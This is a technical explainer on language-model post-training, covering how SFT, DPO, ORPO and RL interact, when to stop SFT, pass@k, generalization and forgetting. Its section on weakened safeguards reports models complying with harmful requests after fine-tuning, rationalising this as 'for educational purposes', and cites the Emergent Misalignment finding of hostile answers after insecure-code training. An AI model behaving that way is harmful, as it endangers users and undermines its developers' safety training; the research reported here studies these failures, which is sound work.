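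The order of the stages affects this calculation. *Olmo 3* compared four versions of its 7-billion-parameter Think model on ten benchmarks. The average score was 70.1 with SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added, and 74.1 with both. RL added 1.8 points after SFT alone but 1.4 after DPO, so a developer who already has a DPO model should measure RL's gain against that model.

Small differences in scores may be noise. When the Olmo 3 team repeated its evaluations, the standard deviation between runs of the same model was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 1.2 on AlpacaEval, and only 0.2 on the broad knowledge test MMLU. The 0.7 points that RL added to the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's GPQA score could therefore easily be chance. Repeating tests also takes computing power, and the team used 10–20% of its computing budget on evaluation while developing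 the 7-billion-parameter model.

The baseline also has to be a serious attempt at SFT. If developers stop SFT too early or use poor demonstrations, they may credit DPO with an improvement that a better SFT run would have delivered for less. The fairest check is to put the same effort into more SFT as into DPO and compare the results.

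## How much supervised training preference tuning needs beforehand

Preference tuning starts from the SFT model's weights, uses that model as its reference, and often relies on labelers' comparisons of answers the model generated. Cutting SFT short weakens all three, but running it too long can leave less for preference tuning to improve.

### What a preference stage takes from its starting model

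If a base model gives an acceptable reply to 1 request in 1,000 and otherwise just continues the text, a batch of 500 answers generated for PPO has a 61% chance of containing no acceptable ones. The reward model would then have only failures to score. Its scores may not mean much either, because reward models normally learn from comparisons between proper answers. Labelers who compare two answers from the base model will find both unacceptable 99.8% of the time.

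A team can get around both problems by running DPO on ready-made pairs from better models, but then the reference model holds training back. The ideal result of preference tuning is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If every acceptable answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every unacceptable one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by $e^5$, or about 148:

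| Acceptable answers before | Acceptable answers at the ideal result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 94% |

A short run on a limited dataset won't reach the ideal result, but the starting point matters in the same way. Lowering $\beta$ would help the weakest model most, but would also let it drift further into answers nobody has judged. A little SFT is usually the easier fix. In the fixed-budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues, using a tenth of the examples for SFT was enough to overcome the cold start in mathematics.

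### Preference tuning on a base model

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested preference tuning without SFT. They trained Mistral 7B on 63,000 preference pairs, starting either from the base model or from a version given SFT on conversations written by GPT-3.5. They used DPO, KTO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and contrastive preference optimization (CPO). IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer.

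The 13 benchmarks included MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's replies in conversation. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored lower on it than SFT alone. KTO and CPO did about as well without SFT as with it. CPO's result isn't surprising, since its loss already includes SFT. But several other tests favored skipping SFT:

| Method | GSM8K, after SFT | GSM8K, no SFT | MMLU, after SFT | MMLU, no SFT | TruthfulQA, after SFT | TruthfulQA, no SFT |
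|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 44.8 | 51.2 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 53.0 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 59.1 | 62.6 | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 41.4 | 52.3 |

SFT alone scored 26.8 on GSM8K, 60.9 on MMLU and 43.7 on TruthfulQA. These scores are weak evidence that SFT is harmful, because the tests hardly require a model to behave like an assistant. A base model can handle them, since MMLU and TruthfulQA only require it to favor the right option from a list, and the GSM8K prompt begins with five solved examples that show what an answer looks like. Saeidi and colleagues also give no scores for the untouched base model. SFT on general conversation may have reduced its mathematical ability and knowledge, in which case DPO alone did better partly by avoiding that loss.

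*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) shows how much a multiple-choice test can miss. The experiments used the same base model, with LoRA and a compressed variant of it, and preference pairs about harmlessness and helpfulness. A separate model scored the answers to provocative prompts for toxicity, with higher scores for less toxic text:

| Model and training | Toxicity score (higher is better) | MMLU |
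|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3 | 59.0% |
| Base model, SFT on harmless answers | 1.9 | 58.3% |
| Base model, DPO on harmlessness | −3.7 | 59.0% |
| Base model, DPO on helpfulness | −9.4 | 59.4% |
| Instruct model | 1.3 | 53.5% |
| Instruct model, DPO on harmlessness | 3.5 | 52.9% |

DPO made the base model's text much worse, even with preference pairs meant to make it safer, while the model's MMLU score stayed the same or rose slightly. The same harmlessness pairs improved the instruction-tuned model. The paper suggests that a base model can't represent the reward well enough for DPO, and recommends SFT first. The high learning rate may also have added to the damage. It was 100 times the rate Saeidi and colleagues used, although LoRA normally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

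Many teams avoid deciding how much SFT to run before preference tuning by downloading an instruction-tuned model, whose developers have already done SFT. Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct and compared preference methods with another round of SFT. DPO and SFT scored about the same on MT-Bench (7.51 and 7.47). DPO scored much higher on TruthfulQA (68.2 compared with 49.5) but lower on GSM8K (33.6 compared with 37.7).

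Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, also report that DPO needs an SFT model to start from and that ORPO depends on one less. Their benchmark scores don't measure that dependence, because all the scored models began with SFT. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.9% after SFT to 40.7% after DPO, which shows only the gain from adding DPO.

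The paper includes a few answers from versions of Llama trained without the initial SFT. Given the start of a film review, "After watching the film, I felt", the DPO model replied, "It's wonderful that I felt moved by the film!" and went on to praise *The Lion King*, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The reply had an assistant's warm tone but confused the assistant with the reviewer. A single answer proves little, but this kind of mistake is to be expected when both answers in each training pair are already written in the correct role.

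### What ORPO's single stage replaces

ORPO trains a base model in one stage, which makes it look like the best case for skipping SFT. Hong and colleagues tested it with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, or in the newer version with GPT-4's own:

| Model | Training | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
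| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's own chat version | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT, then DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |

The Phi-2 rows probably exaggerate ORPO's advantage, because the SFT and DPO baselines may have been poorly trained. When Hong and colleagues ran their own SFT and DPO on Llama 2, the answers were too poor to evaluate, which shouldn't happen with a sound SFT recipe on a model of this size. The comparison with Zephyr, a well-tuned public model, is fairer, and there the two approaches performed about equally well.

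ORPO's loss is mostly the SFT loss, so its results show that a team can merge the two stages but not that a model can do without demonstrations. Merging may not save much computation. In Feng and Pilanci's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO took 20% more computation than DPO and 94% as much as SFT and DPO together.

### DeepSeek's run without SFT

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the best-known model trained without SFT, used RLVR, so it is not an example of preference tuning on a base model.

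Its success at competition mathematics owes much to its starting accuracy of 15.6%. If every problem had that chance of a correct answer, 16 attempts would include at least one 93% of the time. The real figure must be lower because some problems are much harder than others, but the base model clearly produced correct answers that RL could reinforce. A program can also check an answer however strange the text around it is, which might confuse a reward model trained on ordinary chat comparisons.

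R1-Zero's outputs were also hard to read and mixed languages, sometimes within one solution. The rewards covered only the final answer and its format, so a muddled solution received the same reward as a clear one. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek put back a small SFT stage before RL, using thousands of long, readable worked solutions.

Developers still disagree about how necessary SFT is before RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) contrast DeepSeek, which they cite as calling cold-start SFT necessary in its R1 report, with Meta, which warned in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain later RL. Results from R1-Zero suggest that a strong base model can become accurate at mathematics without SFT. It does seem to need some SFT to write solutions that people can follow, and readability is a large part of the goal in preference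 tuning.

### When SFT goes on too long

Meta's warning raises the opposite problem, that the SFT model with the best test score may be the wrong one to train further. Kang and colleagues studied this by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked mathematics solutions and then with GRPO on checked answers, using over a million GPU-hours. Like R1-Zero, these experiments used RLVR, and none included DPO.

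Training for more passes over the same demonstrations kept raising the score after SFT, but not the score after RL. With Mistral NeMo 12B, accuracy after SFT improved for up to four passes, while accuracy after RL stopped improving at two. With Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, but more passes led to a lower score after RL. For Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final result.

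The SFT score can be a similarly misleading guide to choosing demonstrations. Training on short solutions raised it fastest, probably because they resembled what the model would have written anyway, but led to a lower score after RL than training on a random selection.

In most of the experiments, however, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

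The drop probably happens because the model's outputs become less varied. Each pass of SFT makes the demonstrated wording more probable and other solutions less probable, until the model produces nearly the same solution every time and GRPO has few differences to learn from.

### Measuring what is left to improve

Pass@k measures this variety. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that question is

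$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%. Models with similar test scores can differ widely in pass@64. If a model solves half the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A model that solves every problem 40% of the time has a lower pass@1, but its pass@64 is nearly 100%. RL can learn far more from the second model's attempts, because they include both correct and incorrect answers to every problem.

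Kang and colleagues checked how well several measurements taken after SFT ranked the models by their results after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking:

| Measurement after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These figures come from runs that varied the number of examples and passes. When the runs used different selections of demonstrations, pass@64 still did well (0.94 and 0.98), but pass@1 did worse (0.69 and 0.70). Held-out loss isn't useful for comparing these runs, because each selection has its own style and a model has a lower loss on the style it trained on.

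A rising held-out loss may indicate that RL can improve a model less, even if it indicates little about how good the model's answers are now. This could explain why the result for held-out loss seems to contradict InstructGPT, whose labelers preferred SFT models trained long after this loss had begun to rise. Those labelers were judging the SFT models themselves, before any RL.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between accuracy and variety in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they trained small models on human games, then with SFT on puzzles, then with RL that rewarded only fully correct solutions. They compared demonstrations that gave just the winning moves with ones that first explored several lines of play. Training on the moves alone raised pass@1 at every model size, but the larger models gained less and less on pass@16. Demonstrations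 with exploration gave those models a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles, so Shen and colleagues used them before RL.

RL then raised pass@1 throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. This fits the view that RL mostly makes a model's occasional successes reliable. But on hard puzzles, RL also found some correct moves that had almost no probability after SFT, and it reinforced some wrong ones too. A low pass@k therefore suggests that RL will help less, but it doesn't set an absolute limit.

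How much this applies to preference tuning depends on the method. PPO with a reward model also learns from the model's own attempts, so a loss of variety should affect it in much the same way. DPO on ready-made pairs generates nothing during training and may be affected less. But if an SFT model that has lost variety writes the pairs, labelers will be comparing near-duplicates. Yes-or-no labels have hardly any variety to lose, and in Feng and Yang's experiment, starting DPO after nine passes of SFT instead of three changed GPT-2's final accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

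### Matching the SFT model to the preference pairs

The right SFT model also depends on which preference pairs will be used next. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using search tools. The researchers had 6,196 recorded sessions, many with failed searches and needless double-checking, and shortened them using several rules. They then paired each shortened session, as the chosen response, with the original as the rejected one. Both ended in the same answer, so the pairs trained the model to be efficient rather than correct.

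The DPO runs started from two kinds of SFT model. The shared start was a single model trained on the original sessions. The matched start was a separate model for each rule, trained on sessions shortened by that rule.

The harshest rule had a language model delete any step it judged redundant. DPO on the resulting pairs failed from the shared start, and the model's sessions exceeded the length it could handle. From the matched start, DPO on the same pairs raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. The other five rules worked from either start. On MMSearch, which tests searching with text and images, the models scored 53–60% from the shared start and 59–66% from the matched start, which did better for every rule. The original SFT model had scored 64%.

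The shared start's one large advantage was that it shortened sessions more than the matched start did, cutting the average from about 21,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. Chen and colleagues recommend the shared start when cost matters most and the matched start when accuracy does.

A matched model has already learned to work in the style of the chosen sessions, so DPO has less to change, which would explain both the better accuracy and the smaller savings. The evidence is fairly thin because MMSearch has only 171 questions, results on two of the other tests were mixed, and the starting models differed in their demonstrations as well as in how well they fitted the pairs. Still, a failed run is hard to attribute to noise. The failure is also a good reason to do some SFT on the chosen answers before using pairs from elsewhere, as Rafailov and colleagues advised for DPO.

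The same study shows the limits of held-out loss for choosing an SFT checkpoint. For three of the shortening rules, the loss was lowest at step 600 of 1,396. One of these models was also most accurate at that step, at 50.0%, and fell to 45.1% by the last step. The other two were most accurate at the last step, but only by 0.4 and 0.7 points over step 600. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss instead of the last one would therefore have helped the first model much more than it hurt the other two.

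### Deciding when to stop SFT

A team can combine these findings into a test that takes fairly few resources. It needs about 200 prompts that resemble real requests, include each type in realistic proportion, and don't appear in the demonstrations or preference data. The final decision needs a second set of prompts, because on the prompts used to pick it, the best of many checkpoints tends to look slightly better than it is.

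During SFT, the team saves a checkpoint about every half pass through the data and generates 16 answers to each prompt. That makes 3,200 answers per checkpoint, which takes about 0.4 GPU-hours at the speed Yao and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. The two most important figures are how often a single answer is acceptable and how often at least one of the 16 is. The team can also record held-out loss with almost no extra compute and use it to rule out checkpoints that have both a higher loss and worse answers.

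For tasks with checkable results, a program can do the counting. For open-ended answers, a reward model or another language model can pick the best of the 16, and people can compare that answer with a randomly chosen one of the others, without knowing which is which. At $0.67 per comparison, 200 comparisons cost $134. Chance can move the result by about seven points either way, so the picked answer should win well over 57% of the time. If it doesn't, either the answers are much alike or the automatic judge can't identify the better ones, and either is a problem for preference tuning.

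| Single answers | Best of 16 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely acceptable | Rarely acceptable | Continue SFT, or get better demonstrations |
| Sometimes acceptable | Much better | Try a preference stage |
| Sometimes acceptable | Hardly better | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, or add more varied demonstrations |
| Nearly always good enough | Any | Stop after SFT |

Preference tuning should usually start from the last checkpoint before the best-of-16 score levels off or starts to fall. If single answers keep improving after that, the later checkpoint is also worth keeping, because it is the better model to release if preference tuning doesn't work.

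Since nobody has shown that pass@k predicts the results of DPO, a small trial is worth running before the team buys a full set of comparisons. One or two thousand pairs should be enough, ideally with answers from the checkpoint being tested, because pairs from a different model could put it at a disadvantage. The team trains one copy of the checkpoint with DPO on these pairs and another with further SFT, using the same amount of GPU time for each. People then compare the DPO model's answers with the best SFT model's on the second set of prompts. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points, so a win rate above 55% justifies a full preference stage, provided the model hasn't become worse at anything else the team needs.

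## Generalization, forgetting and loss of safeguards after supervised fine-tuning

A model can do well on its new task after SFT and still have become worse in other ways. It may fail when the instructions change slightly, lose skills it had before SFT, or stop refusing dangerous requests. A test set that resembles the training data won't reveal these problems. Most research on them compares SFT with RL on automatically checked answers, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

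### Learning only from other people's answers

In SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the correct tokens before it. In use, it continues from its own tokens, and it has seen few examples of how to recover if these contain a mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The novice sees excellent moves but rarely reaches the positions in which the grandmaster plays them.

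The risk grows with the length of the output. Suppose that at every token the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something unlike the text it trained on. It would avoid this in about 90% of 100-token answers, but in less than 1% of 5,000-token chains of reasoning. After it does write something unlike its training text, it is more likely to make further mistakes.

RLVR and RLHF with PPO reduce this problem by training the model on its own answers, including its mistakes, but DPO on a ready-made dataset doesn't. Zhao and colleagues point out that online preference tuning, which gathers judgments on new answers during training, uses data closer to the answers the model gives.

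### Changing the rules of a card game

The best-known evidence that SFT generalizes poorly comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. One was a card game in which the player makes 24 from four cards using arithmetic. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate city streets by following instructions. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that followed the prompt could have adapted.

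After a first round of SFT, one copy of the model continued with SFT and another with PPO, using equal amounts of computing. A program checked the answers and set the reward. These are the success rates under the changed rule, with navigation scored step by step:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
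| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing the images instead of the rule had a similar effect. With training only on New York routes, RL raised the success rate on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it from 16.7% to 11.1%.

RL's advantage depended partly on letting the model try again after a program returned a message about its wrong answer, a step ordinary RLHF doesn't include. On the text version of the card game, RL with ten rounds of checking raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with only 0.48 points for RL with a single round.

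SFT was still necessary. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model's answers were too long and unstructured to score. But RL couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to training prompts that never changed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the test prompts. The model solved 98% of the original puzzles and none of the renamed ones. When the researchers kept the new prompts but scored the answers by the old names, it solved 93%. The model could still play the game, but it had learned to ignore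 the move names in the prompt because they had always been the same in training.

The remedy was to name the moves with random words in each training example and explain them in the prompt. The researchers also tried demonstrations that included worked reasoning:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
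| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, while worked reasoning did. However, the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of SFT. The worked reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained by RL on the same task, so the SFT models benefited indirectly from RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places, solving only 43% of the original puzzles with Llama 3.1 8B.

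### More answers to each question

Another possible explanation is that SFT usually gets less data. RL might generate eight answers for each question, while an SFT dataset often has only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

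The gap narrowed sharply when SFT used as many correct answers as the model had produced during RL, about 39,000. It closed when the researchers added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, perhaps because many still contained sound steps. The best SFT model, which did better than RL, trained on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

Most of that data came from a model already trained by RL, so the study shows that SFT can transfer what one model learned through RL to another. This is useful to anyone who can download an RL-trained model, but the study doesn't show that a team can skip RL.

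These tests may also partly measure whether answers are in the expected format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, RL raised this to 45.7%, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers lowered it to 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so 1.1% probably means most answers weren't in a form the test accepted.

### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some experiments may have stopped too early. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass, its mathematics scores had improved a lot, but some code and science scores had barely moved, and the model had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, all of these scores were above the base model's.

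For the same number of updates, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes over 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on the science test GPQA, compared with 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Kang and colleagues also found that two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. But sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

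The quality of the solutions mattered too. Ren and colleagues compared their checked reasoning examples with NuminaMath, a public collection with solutions of uneven quality, and with reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game:

| Test | Base model | Checked reasoning | NuminaMath | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| Science (GPQA) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
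| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

Training on reasoning about a number game improved the model's performance on code and science, so it must have learned something more general than arithmetic. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned habits such as checking results and backtracking after mistakes. For models that also process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the generalization gap with RL.

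### Changing the loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute poor generalization to the SFT loss. SFT raises the score of a demonstration's token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the tokens the model least expected get the largest increases. Such a token may be an important step in the solution, but it may also be a mistake or odd wording.

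They reach the same point by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. The reward is then 1 for an answer identical to the demonstration and 0 for anything else, multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This factor is enormous for improbable answers. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

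Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's $t$-th token, and sg, for "stop gradient", means that the program treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. The push on the token's score changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

| Token's probability | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. On five mathematics tests, SFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.3% to 23.6%, and DFT raised it to 37.2%. On the hardest test, which used problems from a 2024 competition, SFT lowered the score from 6.7% to 2.5% and DFT raised it to 8.6%. DFT also outperformed DPO in a separate mathematics experiment on a smaller model.

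Training on NuminaMath made Ren and colleagues' models worse, so DFT may work partly because it ignores the bad parts of the data. It might gain much less on clean demonstrations. The table also suggests that DFT is a poor choice if the demonstrations contain new terms or an unfamiliar format, because it hardly learns from a token with a probability of 0.01.

### Preference tuning on unfamiliar prompts

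Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF did better on new prompts, especially those that differed a lot from the training prompts, but its answers were much less varied. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), also describes RLHF models as generalizing well but producing less varied text, and adds that their probabilities can become a less reliable guide to how often they are right. Users may not notice the loss of variety when they want one good reply, but they probably will when they ask for many options, such as twenty product names.

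In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data, assuming a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. Given these assumptions, the result provides little reason to expect similar performance on prompts of a very different kind.

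All of this evidence is about RLHF. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, as SFT does, so it may not generalize as well as PPO. Varying the prompts is a sensible precaution with either method.

### Imitation without ability

Thinking Machines warns that a weaker model trained on a stronger model's demonstrations can pick up its style and confidence without its accuracy. Style is easier to learn because it recurs in every demonstration, whereas a particular fact or clever step may appear only once in the dataset.

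Ren and colleagues saw this happen with reasoning. Given the same demonstrations, stronger models improved across subjects, while weaker ones wrote much longer answers with little improvement, and some got worse even at mathematics. A judge who likes long, careful-looking answers could easily mistake the extra length for progress. Tests with checkable results are the simplest way to avoid this mistake.

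Microsoft AI (2026) wanted its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to learn its abilities instead of inheriting them by imitating another model, because it believed that imitated intelligence is quicker to acquire but harder to steer. This is a design philosophy, not an experimental result, and imitation can transfer real skill, as it did for Qwen3-14B.

Demonstrations containing facts absent from pretraining are a related problem. Suppose a demonstration names the founder of a small museum, and that name never appeared in pretraining. The model gives the name a low probability, so SFT makes a large update to raise it. One example may not be enough for the model to reproduce the name later, but hundreds of such examples can train it to supply a name whenever someone asks for one. It may then give made-up names for the founders of other museums.

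Writing "I don't know" in a demonstration helps only if the model can't answer the question correctly. If it can, the training teaches it to withhold correct answers. The person writing the demonstration usually can't tell which is the case, but a team can find out by asking the model each question several times before training. The team can then leave out the facts the model never gets right, or write demonstrations that admit uncertainty about them.

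RL can discourage guessing if the reward for a wrong answer is lower than the reward for admitting uncertainty. Preference tuning can do the same, but only if labelers check the facts instead of simply choosing the fuller answer.

### How much a model forgets

A model's skills share the same weights, so training on one task can damage others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs that supervised fine-tuning and RL could each achieve between learning the new task and keeping old skills. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

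SFT lowered scores on unrelated tests, while RL left them nearly unchanged. SFT's losses were largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops on the unrelated tests.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the starting model's on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. A team can measure this distance without knowing which old skills to test.

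To study the measure more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones in pictures. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 70%, "8" 10% and "5" 20%. One solution is to raise "4" to 86% and "8" to 12%, which leaves 2% for "5". If a demonstration labels the picture "8", the network may instead end up with 96% on "8" and 2% on each of the others. Both solutions give a correct answer 98% of the time, but the first is 0.30 nats from the starting point and the second is 2.72.

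RL tends toward the nearer solution because it reinforces correct answers that the network already gives. SFT moves toward whatever labels are in the data. When the researchers chose labels that minimized the distance, SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm.

In this experiment, the distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert quotes that figure in the textbook, but in language models the distance explained 71%.

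Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this mainly to RL's use of the model's own current answers as training data. GRPO usually caused about the same small amount of forgetting with or without a KL penalty. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain.

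SFT may change more inside the model than the task requires. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, examined Gemma 3 1B before and after SFT using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features. Features unrelated to the training task changed as well. The study covers only one small model, and an autoencoder built for the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

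*RL's Razor* separates the effects of two features of RL, training on the model's own answers and using bad answers as negative examples. Training on the model's own answers preserved old skills better, with or without negative examples. DPO on a fixed dataset has negative examples but usually not the model's current answers, so its forgetting may resemble that of SFT more than that of RL. RLHF with PPO can also cause forgetting, which is why OpenAI mixed pretraining text into that stage of InstructGPT's training.

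### Weakened safeguards

Refusing dangerous requests is a trained behavior, so later SFT can weaken it too, even if the new data contains nothing dangerous. After Ren and colleagues used SFT to train models on mathematics, the models reasoned better but complied with more harmful requests. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes justified complying by treating a request as "for educational purposes". Compliance rose much more when the demonstrations included reasoning than when they gave only the final solutions to the same problems. These were base models, so the experiment doesn't show how much SFT would weaken a finished assistant's refusals.

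After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored 27 points lower on safety than the Instruct version. The two were also trained on different safety demonstrations, so long reasoning may explain only part of the gap.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

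Preference tuning carries a similar risk. Razin and colleagues found that displacement during DPO cut one model's refusal rate by more than half. Preference data about helpfulness could also weaken refusals if labelers consistently chose the answer that complied.

There is less evidence on how to prevent the loss of safeguards than on the loss itself. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests when they measured how well models kept their old skills, and the average score across all the tests fell less with RL than with SFT. Methods that reduce forgetting may therefore protect refusals as well. Whatever the method, a team should test the model before and after training, using both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests.

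### Mixing in old data and making smaller updates

Thinking Machines tried several remedies while building an assistant for its own staff. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well but lacked information about the company. They trained it on raw company documents rather than demonstrations, but used the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning. To protect the model's existing behavior, they mixed in ordinary chat prompts with answers generated by Qwen3-8B itself.

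| Training | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Adding 30% chat data prevented most of the damage, but no mixture fully preserved the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still became worse at following instructions.

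A lower learning rate involves a similar trade-off. Chen and colleagues found that cutting the rate to a tenth reduced forgetting during SFT, but the model never learned the new task as well, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. Lin and colleagues found that penalizing distance from the starting model helped with changed instructions, though less than varied prompts did.

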